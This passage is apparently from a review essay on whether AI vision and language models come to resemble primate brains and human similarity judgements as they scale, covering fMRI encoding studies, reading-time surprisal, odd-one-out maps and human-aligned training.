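The main counterargument is that different mechanisms can give equally good predictions. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes leading models that seemed to predict brain activity equally well. The models differed when researchers used them to design images that should make neurons fire at precise levels, and showed these images to monkeys. Reverse prediction raises a similar doubt, since a model may get the right answer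 using features that the brain does not have.

*Breaking the jar*, an essay in The Transmitter, argues that models of the brain should include the body because the body inevitably shapes brain function. Most of the networks in the studies above process a still photograph and produce a label or a list of numbers. They don't control eye movements or reaching, so even a network with a perfect score on the usual tests would still miss much of what vision is for.

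Mineault thinks the platonic hypothesis makes convergence the default expectation, so it becomes central to study where capable networks and brains diverge. If the hypothesis held exactly for the brain, neuroscientists could just wait for AI models to improve. He thinks it does not, and his post lists four gaps between networks and brains, the first two in prediction and geometry.

Reverse prediction exposed the geometry gap. Mineault thinks this gap is compatible with evidence that networks and brains share a small number of dimensions, because the shared ones may have high variance while each network also has many weaker dimensions of its own. He also points out that in recordings from the V1 of mice and macaques, the variance along the $n$th strongest direction is roughly proportional to $1/n^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ close to 1, so the tenth direction has about a tenth of the variance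 of the first. Stringer and colleagues, who made the mouse recordings, argue that this is a balance, because with a smaller $\alpha$, tiny changes in an image could change the response abruptly, and with a larger one, the code would carry less information.

The predictive gap is the half of the variance in IT neurons that networks still don't explain. Mineault notes that scores have stayed at a similar level for ten years, and concludes that vision models and brains are not converging. The evidence supports him for monkey IT and current training methods. Human recordings are a partial exception, but the gains were small and may not survive a test in the reverse direction. Mineault also sees no sign that larger and more diverse datasets will close the gap.

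Training networks to predict what happens next might help more. *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI* (Kar, 2026) compared image and video networks with people and with macaque IT. Among the video networks, predictive world models, which are trained this way, matched IT most closely. They also coped well when a video's appearance changed but its motion stayed the same, unlike most networks trained to recognise videos. But even they failed to reproduce a shift in IT's responses, which at first depend mainly on what an object looks like and later represent its motion regardless of appearance.

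## Do larger language models resemble the human brain more?

Vision networks fit the monkey visual system better as they become more accurate, but only up to a point. Similar tests on language models use brain recordings from people listening to stories or reading. In 2023, scaling up language models seemed to keep improving their fit to the brain for much longer than it had in vision. Later work suggests that part of this gain came from the way researchers fit models to the brain data. Larger models are also worse at predicting how fast people read.

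### From a story to a brain scan

Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, used recordings of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories. They fitted their encoding models as follows:

1. Run the transcript through a language model and record one layer's representation of each word. This representation also depends on the preceding text, up to 512 tokens.
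2. Resample these numbers to match the scanner, which records the brain every two seconds.
3. Allow for the slow response of blood flow by including the layer's numbers from 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds earlier.
4. Fit a separate regression for every voxel (a small cube of brain tissue) and test it on stories left out of the fitting.

For voxel $v$ at time $t$, the prediction is

$$\hat y_v(t)=\sum_{d\in\{2,4,6,8\}} w_{v,d}^{\top}\,h(t-d)$$

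where $h(t-d)$ is the layer's representation of the words heard $d$ seconds earlier and $w_{v,d}$ is a list of fitted weights. The team did this for each layer and reported the best one.

They compared six sizes of OPT, an open family of language models from Meta. The average correlation across the cortex rose by about 15 per cent from the model with 125 million parameters to the one with 30 billion. This is a relative gain, so a correlation of 0.10 would become 0.115. The fitted line rose by about 4.4 per cent for each tenfold increase in size.

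Above 30 billion parameters, the gains stopped. Antonello and colleagues suspect that this is because wider layers give the regression more features to weigh, while the amount of brain data stays the same. With four delays, the number of features is four times the width of the layer:

| OPT model | Units per layer | Features in the regression |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 768 | 3,072 |
| 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 8,192 |
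| 13 billion | 5,120 | 20,480 |
| 30 billion | 7,168 | 28,672 |
| 66 billion | 9,216 | 36,864 |
| 175 billion | 12,288 | 49,152 |

Each person had about 33,000 training scans, so the features outnumber the scans for models with 66 billion parameters or more. If this explanation is right, the plateau reflects a shortage of brain data and is little evidence that the largest models are less brain-like. Brain data from ten times as many stories raised the smallest model's score by 122 per cent, far more than a tenfold increase in parameters did.

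### A plateau at three billion parameters

*Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (Oota, Rowtula and colleagues, 2026), the most recent retest, found that the gains stop much earlier. It tested how well models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 families, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, predicted the brain activity of nine people who had listened to stories in a scanner. In all three families, models with 3 billion parameters did about as well as those with 7 to 14 billion. For Qwen2.5, the average difference between the 3-billion and 14-billion versions was 0.000, while the 1.5-billion version scored 0.07 lower than either. The same pattern appeared when the nine people read the stories instead.

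These scores are shares of an estimated ceiling, based on how well other people's brain activity predicts a given person's. Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters already reached 0.92, which left larger models little room to improve. The regressions had only 3,737 training scans, so a layer with 2,048 units would give them more than twice as many features as scans. The models also received at most 20 preceding words, so the tests could not show any advantage large models have with long passages. The lack of brain data is probably not the whole explanation, because Antonello and colleagues found that larger models tended to do better even with about an hour of recordings.

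Larger models can also seem to fit the brain better because their wider layers have more features. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 25 fMRI studies, describes a test of this by Lin and colleagues, who compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width. Once they controlled for width, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. The review still concludes that the evidence supports the prediction that larger and more capable models fit the brain better, partly because two other recent studies found such a trend. But a trend that shrinks or reverses when the number of features is held constant is weak support for convergence.

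### Fit levels off while reasoning improves

Scale includes training data as well as parameters, and a single model can be tested repeatedly as it learns. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) did this with eight Pythia language models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested 34 published copies of each model, saved at stages from untrained to fully trained on about 300 billion tokens.

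The brain data came from five collections and covered the language network, regions mainly in the left hemisphere that respond to language but hardly at all to arithmetic or music. The team found comparable units in the models with the kind of test neuroscientists use to locate this network in a person. They selected the units that responded most strongly to sentences compared with a control, such as lists of non-words. Every model contributed the same number of units, so wider models had no advantage in the regression.

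The models' fit to brain data stayed at the level of an untrained model for the first 128 million tokens, then rose sharply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens (less than 3 per cent of the way through training) and levelled off. The curves were very similar across model sizes, and size did not reliably predict fit when the number of features was fixed.

AlKhamissi and colleagues compared these curves with two kinds of skill. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of the rules of a language, such as subject-verb agreement. Functional competence is the use of language to reason about the world, which the team measured with tests of science knowledge, common sense and social reasoning. Brain fit followed formal competence significantly more closely than functional competence, which developed later and kept growing after brain fit had levelled off.

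*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) argues for separating competence in language from competence in thought, which gives a reason to expect this result. If the language network handles the rules and patterns of language and other regions handle reasoning, there is no reason to expect a model that gets better at reasoning to fit the language network better. The plateau would then reflect the choice of brain regions, and the fit to regions involved in reasoning might still be rising. AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend testing those regions next.

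The link with formal competence is only a correlation between curves that rise early and then flatten, and many other things a model learns early would produce a similar curve. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) offers more specific evidence. As training proceeds, models predict activity in the left hemisphere increasingly well relative to the right. This difference grows with formal competence, but not with performance on arithmetic or on an artificial bracket-matching language. Language relies more on the left hemisphere in most people, so we would expect this pattern if grammatical knowledge helps models predict brain activity.

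Oota and colleagues found evidence against a close link between formal linguistic competence and brain fit. They compressed models by storing parameters less precisely or removing some. This made the models worse at syntax, word forms and discourse, but usually left brain fit almost unchanged. The models with about 1 billion parameters scored well on linguistic tests but had a clearly worse brain fit. Formal competence and brain fit may therefore develop together in training without one depending directly on the other.

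### Sentence length, position and other shortcuts

A more basic objection is that much of the fit may have little to do with language. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) argues against relying too heavily on brain scores, because simple features, such as the length of a sentence and its position in a passage, may account for much of the brain activity that a language model predicts.

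Suppose a person's brain responses weaken over each passage because their attention drifts. A language model's representation of a sentence also contains information about the sentence's position, since later sentences have more text before them. A regression can use that information to predict the weakening responses, and the model will appear brain-like even if it represents the meaning of the sentences in a completely different way.

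Antonello and colleagues found a real case of this in some voxels, where responses drifted during the first minute or so of each scan. The language models' long context carried information about how recently the story had begun, which the regression could use to predict the drift. This inflated the measured fit by up to 20 per cent, mainly in areas that process the sounds of speech, so the team excluded the first 100 seconds of each test story.

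How researchers split the data into training and test sets can have an even larger effect. One widely used dataset contains passages on 24 topics. If a random half of the sentences is used for training, most test sentences come from passages that also appear in the training data, and the regression can exploit whatever sentences from the same passage have in common. When AlKhamissi and colleagues held out whole topics instead, the trained models' scores halved.

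Untrained models lost an even larger share of their score, but under the stricter test they still scored about half as high as trained ones. The untrained models that fit best had designs that combine information across words and mark each word's position. AlKhamissi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that integrating context is important for brain-like representations. We would also expect this result if position itself explained part of the fit.

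There are several replies to the objection:

- AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the fit dropped when they replaced the text given to a trained model with random tokens, so the model's response to the actual words does contribute. CKA failed this check, because it gave similar scores for real and random text.
- Other researchers removed simpler features first and tested what remained. According to López-Cardona and colleagues, Merlin and Toneva still found a match in language regions after controlling for individual words and for how well the model predicts the next word. An earlier study by Oota and colleagues found that specific linguistic properties also contribute.
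- *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) tested the link by intervention. It compared models trained to lose their fit to brain recordings with control models trained to keep it. The models that lost the fit did worse on linguistic tasks across several combinations of model and dataset.

The intervention is the strongest of these replies, because if the fit came only from sentence length and position, removing it would probably do little damage to the model's linguistic skill. Together, the replies make it likely that some of the fit reflects language. They do not show that the language-related part grows with scale, and the controls for layer width suggest that it may not.

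### Reading times move the other way

Another way to compare language models with people is to measure how long readers spend on each word. People slow down at words they do not expect, and a language model's probabilities provide a measure of how unexpected a word is. Its surprisal is

$$S(w_t)=-\log P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

With base-2 logarithms, a word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a probability of 1/64 has a surprisal of 6.

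Studies of older and smaller networks had found that better language models predicted reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the reverse for 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used reading times from 181 people who read ten stories word by word, and eye movements from ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials. They predicted the times from simple features, including word length and position in the sentence, then measured how much the prediction improved when they added each model's surprisal, a measure of how unexpected the model found each word. In every family and on both datasets, the smallest model improved the prediction most, and each larger one improved it less.

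Oh and Schuler traced the problem to names, nouns and adjectives, which people read more slowly than the larger models' surprisal implied. For example, a small model might give "White" a probability of 1/64 after "The naturalist Gilbert", while a large model that has processed many texts about this eighteenth-century author might give it 1/2. The word's surprisal falls from 6 bits to 1, but a reader who has never heard of him still slows down. The larger models have memorised sequences from far more text than anyone could read, so they too easily predict words that are unfamiliar to people.

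This does not contradict the rise in brain fit that Antonello and colleagues reported. An encoding model weights thousands of features separately, so it can give little or no weight to those that are not humanlike. Surprisal is a single number per word, and a regression that rescales it the same way for every word cannot correct it only for names.

Later studies found similar results, though none tested the largest models of 2025 or 2026. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the Pythia models' match to reading times declined as they became better than people at predicting the next word. In the larger models, brain fit and the match to reading times were negatively correlated late in training. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times* (2024) found a more extreme mismatch when people reread a text. Surprisal predicted how long people took on the first reading but not on the second, because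 a language model with the text already in its context predicts the repeated words almost perfectly, so surprisal falls close to zero.

The amount of training text may matter as well as size. Oh and Schuler found that small OPT models predicted both text and reading times better than GPT-2 models of similar size, possibly because they were trained on about twelve times as much text. GPT-Neo models were trained on still more text but did no better than OPT. More text may therefore help a small model predict human reading times up to a point, whereas adding parameters makes its predictions worse.

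### Brain-like parts that do little of the work

Even a good fit to brain data doesn't show whether a model uses its brain-like features to solve a task. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, tested this in 17 language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier words into the representation of the current one, and large models have thousands of them.

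The human data came from an experiment in which people looked at seven icons arranged in an abstract pattern, such as AAABAAA, and chose the eighth (here B). Electrodes on the scalp recorded their electrical brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). Pinier and colleagues calculated how much the average signal from the front of the head differed between each pair of the eight patterns. The language models solved a version of the task with words or symbols in place of icons.

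Each head received two main scores. The brain score compared the head's output with the EEG data using RSA. The other score measured the head's influence on the answer. To calculate it, the researchers scrambled the pattern in a prompt, inserted the head's output from an intact prompt, and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Across the heads of a model, the correlation between the two scores averaged 0.017 and never exceeded 0.077.

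The team then removed heads in order of different scores and compared the damage with removing the same number at random:

| Heads removed first | Largest extra loss of accuracy | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Those with most influence on the answer | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Those that best represent the abstract pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Those most like the EEG data | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

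The brain-like heads were of some use, since removing them did more damage than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models. But some of the most humanlike behaviour contributed very little. Many of the brain-like heads in the first model focused on the symbol that appeared only once, which people also tended to look at. All 17 models had heads of this kind, but removing them did less damage, on average, than removing random heads.

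The weak correlation is less conclusive than it seems. Each head's brain score rests on only 28 distances between eight patterns, all from one group average, so the scores are noisy and the noise would hide a real link. Testing 17 models does not solve this problem, because all of them were compared with the same 28 distances. The EEG signal may also reflect how people inspected the icons as much as how they worked out the answer. The removal experiment is better evidence, although other heads may have compensated for some of those removed.

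Pinier and colleagues think their result does not necessarily conflict with Merlin and Toneva's finding that models trained to match brain activity less closely get worse at language. Pinier and colleagues removed individual attention heads during a puzzle, while Merlin and Toneva retrained whole models and tested them on language. The puzzle also requires little of what the brain's language network does, so the result is a reason to interpret brain scores cautiously rather than a direct test of language comprehension.

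### Film, sound and conversation

According to López-Cardona and colleagues, the platonic hypothesis implies that models trained on several modalities should fit the brain better than models trained on one. In *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared seven models that process video, sound and text together with the brain activity of four people watching the sitcom *Friends*. They found that the models' relative similarity to brain activity was stable across viewers. They also cite earlier work in which multimodal features improved predictions most in association cortex, the regions that combine information from different senses. Because the seven models differ in design as well as size, the comparison does not isolate the effect of scale.

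They also tried to use the brain's organisation to improve the models. They added small modules to each of three models, one for each of seven large networks in the human cortex, and trained each module on questions about scenes that had strongly engaged its network. After further training on five public benchmarks, these modules outperformed randomly initialised ones of the same size in 14 of 15 comparisons, by 3.3 percentage points on average. But the randomly initialised modules had not been trained on the scene questions, so the gain could come from that extra training rather than from using brain data to divide the questions.

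People in conversation produce language as well as understand it. In recordings of natural dialogue, *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) found that the features explaining the fit between model and brain, which ranged from low-level to high-level, varied with the type of processing, the model's layer and the brain region. The study used only three models and one dataset, but its results suggest that a plateau in people listening silently may not apply to people who are talking.

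## Do models group things as people do?

Besides brain recordings, researchers compare models with people's judgements of similarity and the categories people use. These comparisons often use the distances between a model's representations without first fitting a regression.

### Which of three is the odd one out?

In the odd-one-out task, a person looks at photographs of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The choice also shows which two the person finds most similar, without a rating scale that different people might use differently. The standard photographs come from THINGS, a collection covering 1,854 nameable objects. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* includes 4.70 million judgements about them.

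There are about 1.06 billion possible triplets, so even these answers cover less than half a per cent. To predict the rest, researchers fit a map that gives each object $i$ a list of weights $w_i$, most of them zero and none negative. The similarity of two objects is the inner product of their lists, $S_{ij}=w_i^\top w_j$, and the probability that a person picks $k$ as the odd one out is

$$P(k\text{ is odd})=\frac{\exp(S_{ij})}{\exp(S_{ij})+\exp(S_{ik})+\exp(S_{jk})}$$

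*Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), which introduced the method, uses the example of a tomato and milk. People might pair them if the third object is a table, but not if it is wine. Some invented weights show how the map handles this:

| | Food | Drink | Furniture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Milk | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Table | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Wine | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |

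The similarity of tomato and milk is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5, and both have a similarity of 0 to the table. The table is therefore the odd one out with probability $e^{1.5}/(e^{1.5}+1+1)$, or 0.69. If wine replaces the table, milk and wine have a similarity of 3.5, and the tomato becomes the odd one out with probability 0.83, even though the weights for tomato and milk are unchanged.

The weights start random. A computer adjusts them to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, while a penalty pushes unnecessary weights to zero. Researchers then name each dimension by looking at the objects with the highest weights on it. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* uses a 66-dimensional map fitted to 4.7 million answers, with dimensions such as "red", "round" and "animal-related".

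People disagree about some triplets more than others. Most would pick the candelabra as the odd one out from a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but a knife, a table and a candelabra have no obvious answer. Researchers had 25 people answer each of 1,000 triplets and estimated a noise ceiling of about 67 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

The answers also reflect broad categories more than fine distinctions, because three random objects rarely include two birds. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) therefore treats them as mainly reflecting high-level categories. There is also no single correct basis for the judgements. In Mur and colleagues' study, one person arranged the photographs by shape while the others mostly arranged them by category. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*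 had separate groups judge the same 190 objects by appearance, by function or by where one would find them, to build a separate model of each kind of similarity. The THINGS map describes how people judge similarity on average when nobody tells them what to compare.

### Training data and objective matter more than size

In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) tested a wide range of vision networks on the THINGS triplets. For each triplet, they identified the two photographs whose representations in the network had the highest cosine similarity and counted the third as the network's answer.

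Networks' agreement with human answers was barely correlated with their ImageNet accuracy (0.099) and unrelated to their number of parameters. Agreement varied widely among networks of the same design trained with different objectives, but little among different designs trained with the same objective. Among self-supervised networks, for example, contrastive ones agreed with people more than those that learned from matching views alone, despite lower ImageNet accuracy.

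Training data made the clearest difference after the team fitted a linear transformation to some of the human answers and tested it on other photographs. Networks trained on captioned images, or on a private collection of about three billion labelled images, reached 60 to 61.5 per cent. This is about four-fifths of the way from guessing to the ceiling, so most of the information needed for humanlike answers was already in the representation. But results varied little across captioned collections ranging from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, and the team suspects that more data would not close the gap. Networks trained on EcoSet, a collection intended to bring networks closer to human perception, matched human answers less often than ImageNet networks did.

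Two other datasets, in which people arranged photographs on a screen, showed the same overall pattern. But the networks date from 2022 or earlier, and most comparisons of size used ImageNet classifiers, so the result is weaker evidence about today's largest models. Gokce and Schrimpf found that the behavioural match to primates improves with scale, which seems to conflict with this result. However, they compared which objects networks and primates confuse, and a network can make humanlike mistakes without judging similarity as people do.

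### Asking a language model

A language model can simply answer the odd-one-out question. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected about 4.7 million answers each from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. GPT-3.5 received the name and a short description of each object, and Gemini received the photographs. The team then fitted a map to each model's answers, using the same method as for people:

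| | People | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answers that the map predicts | 64.1% | 56.7% | 63.4% |
| Best possible, given inconsistent answers | 67.2% | 65.1% | 73.8% |
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | – | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 |
| Dimensions needed to explain choices about an object | 7–13 | 3–8 | 2–10 |

Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the human map, so the equal number is not evidence of agreement. The overlap in content is more informative. All three maps had dimensions for animals, food and transport, and 38 dimensions were common to all three at a looser correlation threshold of 0.2. Even at the stricter threshold of 0.4, two matched dimensions may share as little as 16 per cent of their variance.

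The models had separate dimensions for things like vegetables, headwear and livestock, which people tended to include in broader ones. The human map had dimensions for red, white and black that both models lacked. This is unsurprising for GPT-3.5, which had only text. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, found a similar limit across 4,442 words. Language models matched people on features unrelated to the senses and movement, but not on features that depend on them. Gemini had the photographs and matched people better on shape, but it still had no dimension for red or black.

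These maps summarise a model's answers, which can be more humanlike than the distances in its representation. Du and colleagues compared the two in open models, using 48 objects. For Qwen2-VL, which processes images and text, similarities derived from its answers correlated with human similarities at 0.70, but those derived from its cosine distances correlated at only 0.42. For Llama 3.1, a text model, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. Humanlike answers therefore don't show that the distances in a model's representation are humanlike. The study provides little evidence about scale, because it did not compare different sizes of the same model. In a small test on 2,171 triplets, GPT-4 still differed notably from people.

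### The same answer for different reasons

A model and a person may base the same answer on different properties. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues studied this in VGG-16, an image classifier that neuroscientists often use. They generated 20 million odd-one-out answers from its representations of 24,102 photographs and fitted a map with 70 dimensions, alongside a human map with 68. The similarity structures of the two maps correlated at 0.55.

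Two raters judged whether each dimension reflected how things look or what they are, without knowing which map it came from. Most human dimensions were about meaning, such as being food or an animal. Many more of the network's dimensions were about appearance, or mixed appearance with meaning. Four other networks showed the same bias, although it was smaller in CLIP, which learned from captions. Some of the difference might come from the photographs. The network's map used 13 photographs per object and the human map used only one, so only the network's map could reflect differences in colour or background between photographs of the same thing.

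The best-matched dimensions had correlations of up to 0.80, but even dimensions that seemed equivalent could differ in content. One dimension appeared to represent animals in both maps. Animals consistently had high weights on it in the human map, but in the network's map some animals had very low weights, and cages and mesh had high ones.

Mahner and colleagues then removed dimensions one at a time to find which mattered most for each answer. In a sizeable share of triplets, the network and people chose the same object but relied on different dimensions. A person might pair a robin with a sparrow because both are birds, while a network might pair them because both photographs show something small and brown against leaves. As with encoding models and stitching, correlated properties can make networks and people look more alike than they are.

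### Categories and their typical members

People also treat some members of a category as better examples than others, such as a robin rather than a penguin as an example of a bird. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models reflect both human categories and how typical each member is. They digitised data from 1970s psychology experiments, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared it with more than 40 models of 300 million to 72 billion parameters.

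For the categories, they used k-means, which sorts vectors into a chosen number of clusters so that each vector is close to the centre of its cluster. They set the number of clusters to the number of human categories, then measured the overlap with a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The score averaged about 0.55 across models, using each model's best layer. BERT, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Word vectors from the early 2010s did about as well as many recent models.

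To test typicality, the team measured the cosine similarity between the vector for an item, such as "robin", and the vector for its category, "bird". They correlated these similarities with people's typicality ratings. In the input layer, the correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that predict the next word. The correlation was even lower in the layers that separated the categories best.

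Larger models did not do much better on either task. OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters, was saved at 57 points during training. Its overlap with human categories reached 80 per cent of the final value within about the first tenth of training. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the fit to brain recordings rose similarly early. Both results suggest that models learn the broad groupings early and gain little more from further training.

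### Do models compress more than people?

Shani and colleagues explain the difference as a trade-off. Categories save effort by treating different things as the same, at the cost of losing detail. They score a grouping $C$ of items $X$ by

$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{\log_2|X|-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}|c|\log_2|c|}_{\text{complexity}}+\beta\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}\sum_{i\in c}\lVert e_i-\bar e_c\rVert^2}_{\text{spread}}$$

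where $|c|$ is the number of items in category $c$, $e_i$ is the vector for item $i$ and $\bar e_c$ is the centre of the category. Complexity is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is, so a few large categories have low complexity. Spread is high when a category contains items with very different vectors. A low total means a more efficient grouping, and the team set $\beta$ to 1.

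Every model's clusters had a lower total than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep less efficient concepts that preserve more meaning and support flexible reasoning.

The method makes this result likely whatever the models have learned. The spread term needs a vector for every item, and the human data consist of category memberships and ratings, so the vectors used to score human categories presumably come from a model as well. K-means chooses its clusters to minimise exactly this spread. Suppose a model places six animals along a line, with the robin at 0, the sparrow at 1, the penguin at 8, the cod at 9, the trout at 10 and the salmon at 11:

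| Grouping | Complexity | Spread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human categories: three birds, three fish | 1.00 | 6.67 | 7.67 |
| K-means: robin and sparrow, then all the rest | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.83 |

K-means gets the better total by putting the penguin with the fish. The overlap score of 0.55 had already shown that the model's layout differs from the human categories, and the better total is further evidence of that, but not that the model compresses more. If we had vectors for one person's concepts, k-means would usually beat that person's own categories in the same way. The balance between the two terms is also somewhat arbitrary, because multiplying all the vectors by ten makes the spread a hundred times larger and leaves the complexity unchanged. A fairer test could put both sets of vectors on the same scale, run k-means on the human odd-one-out map too, and compare the curves.

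The typicality result is harder to dismiss, but it concerns only how close a model places words to each other. A model could have the information that robins are typical birds without placing "robin" especially close to "bird". *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) asked models directly how likely a member of a category is to have some feature, and how likely something with that feature is to belong to the category. Across 64 general statements about categories, individual models' answers correlated with people's at 0.38 to 0.85 on the first question and 0.34 to 0.77 on the second. The answers are not typicality ratings, but they draw on related knowledge about what members of a category have in common. Together with Du and colleagues' comparison of answers and distances, these results suggest that many models can use finer knowledge of categories than the raw distances between words show.

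### Training towards human judgements

If distances do not match human judgements on their own, researchers can train a network until they do. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which *Nature* published in November 2025, developed a method called AligNet:

1. Fit a linear transformation to a large vision network's representation so that its distances predict people's answers on THINGS. This adjusted network is the teacher, and it matched 61.7 per cent of the answers.
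2. Sort ImageNet photographs into clusters using the teacher's representation, and form triplets in which two photographs usually come from the same cluster.
3. Record how probable each odd-one-out answer is according to the teacher, including its uncertainty.
4. Train other vision networks, the students, until their own distances give similar probabilities.

The teacher is needed because human answers are expensive to collect, whereas a network can label any number of triplets. To test the students, the team collected new human judgements at three levels. Coarse triplets contain three very different things, fine triplets contain three things from one category, and boundary triplets contain two things from one category and one from another.

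| Level | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The networks were already good at telling categories apart. Their main weakness was in relating distant categories, where one ordinary classifier scored 36 per cent, barely better than guessing. That classifier represented lizards as close to some plants and fruit with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After training, it represented them as close to other animals. Scores can exceed the rate at which people agree with each other because the correct answer is the majority's choice, and individuals often choose differently.

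The students' uncertainty became more humanlike too. For coarse triplets, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and the time people took to answer was between −0.01 and 0.18 before the training and about 0.5 after it. The training also improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons where networks learned new categories from one labelled example per category. On a set of photographs chosen because they mislead networks, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

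The student networks' representations were dissimilar at first and became much more alike as the networks learned to match people. This looks like agreement among models rising together with agreement with people, but all the students learned from one teacher, which would make them more alike whether or not the teacher was humanlike.

The gains are evidence that scale alone does not make representations humanlike. The networks had already been trained extensively on images, but their distances came close to human judgements only after people's answers were used in training. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, likewise found that size did not explain why some of the 162 models they studied had more of the widely shared dimensions that help predict human judgements. Ordinary training still supplied most of the information,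 since a linear transformation was enough to turn a pretrained network into the teacher. The human answers mainly changed how much each part of that information counted.

### What is known about frontier models

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the three levels. These much larger models roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision networks, but did clearly worse than the AligNet students. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) has since applied the idea of training towards human dimensions to multimodal language models.

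Studies from 2026 include newer models but mostly test other kinds of judgement. *CogGym* (2026) compares models with people's average answers across a large collection of cognitive tasks:

| Model | $R^2$, text tasks | $R^2$, image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Human reference | 0.93 | 0.95 |

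The larger Claude models match people's groupings better, especially on images, though Opus 4.7 is also newer than the other two Claude models. The trend is much weaker among OpenAI's models, where GPT-5.2 scored 0.51 on text and the older GPT-4o scored 0.52. All the models score far below the human reference.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) measures how closely 45 vision models match people in perceptual grouping, the tendency to see separate elements as belonging together. On one of its four tasks, the human-likeness score was 0.733 for GPT-5, 0.450 for GPT-5.4 and 0.735 for GPT-5.5, so newer versions did not improve steadily. Perceptual grouping differs from conceptual similarity, since it concerns which parts of an image go together rather than whether a robin is like a penguin.

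*Aligned Machine* (2026) compares models' similarity judgments with people's. It tests embedding models, which produce vectors for search and similar uses, rather than the leading chat models. Text models agreed with people's comparisons 57 to 69 per cent of the time, and multimodal models only 52 to 57 per cent.

No one appears to have published an odd-one-out map of any 2026 frontier model on the scale of Du and colleagues' study, or a comparison of small and large versions of such a model on the THINGS triplets. Outside researchers could collect the models' answers, but they cannot check them against the distances between closed models' internal vectors, which the companies do not release.

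## Are the features that models share also the ones people use?

Two models can score equally well against human data and still resemble people in different ways. To find out whether the models share the same human-like features, researchers split a representation into separate dimensions and check whether each one appears in other models and whether it appears in people.

### Two scores for every dimension

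Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, scored more than 200,000 dimensions from vision networks:

1. They ran 72,128 photographs of everyday scenes through a network and found the principal components of each layer. These are uncorrelated directions of variation, ordered from the one along which the photographs differ most to the one along which they differ least. Each counts as one dimension.
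2. With 872 other photographs, they used regression to predict each photograph's position along a dimension from another network's representation, and repeated this for every other network in the set. The median correlation between predicted and actual positions is the dimension's universality.
3. They predicted the same positions from the fMRI responses of eight people who had viewed the 872 photographs. The average correlation is the dimension's brain similarity.

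A dimension has high universality if it recurs across independently trained networks. The third step predicts the network's activity from brain activity, as Muzellec and Kar did with monkeys, so a feature that only the network has gets a low score instead of going unnoticed.

Chen and Bonner compared the two scores in four sets of networks:

| What varied among the networks | Dimensions | Correlation between the two scores | After allowing for each component's rank |
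|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting point (20 networks) | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Architecture (19) | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
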